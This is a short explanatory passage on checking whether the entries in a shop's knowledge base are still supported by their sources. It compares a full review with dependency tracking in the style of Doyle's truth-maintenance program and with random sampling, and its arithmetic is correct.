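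None of these methods directly checks whether the current content has support. To check that, someone has to compare the current entries with their current sources. The shop could do this without the log, and the amount of work depends on the size of the knowledge base rather than the length of its history. At five minutes each, 300 entries would take 25 hours. If the shop recorded dependencies as Doyle's program does, it would only have to check the entries whose sources had changed, provided that someone had already checked the others.

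If even that is too much, the shop can check a random sample. If it finds no faults in 59 entries drawn at random from a large knowledge base, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the entries are faulty. In a knowledge base of 300 entries, more than ten could still be faulty, so the shop should read every entry for which a mistake would be expensive.
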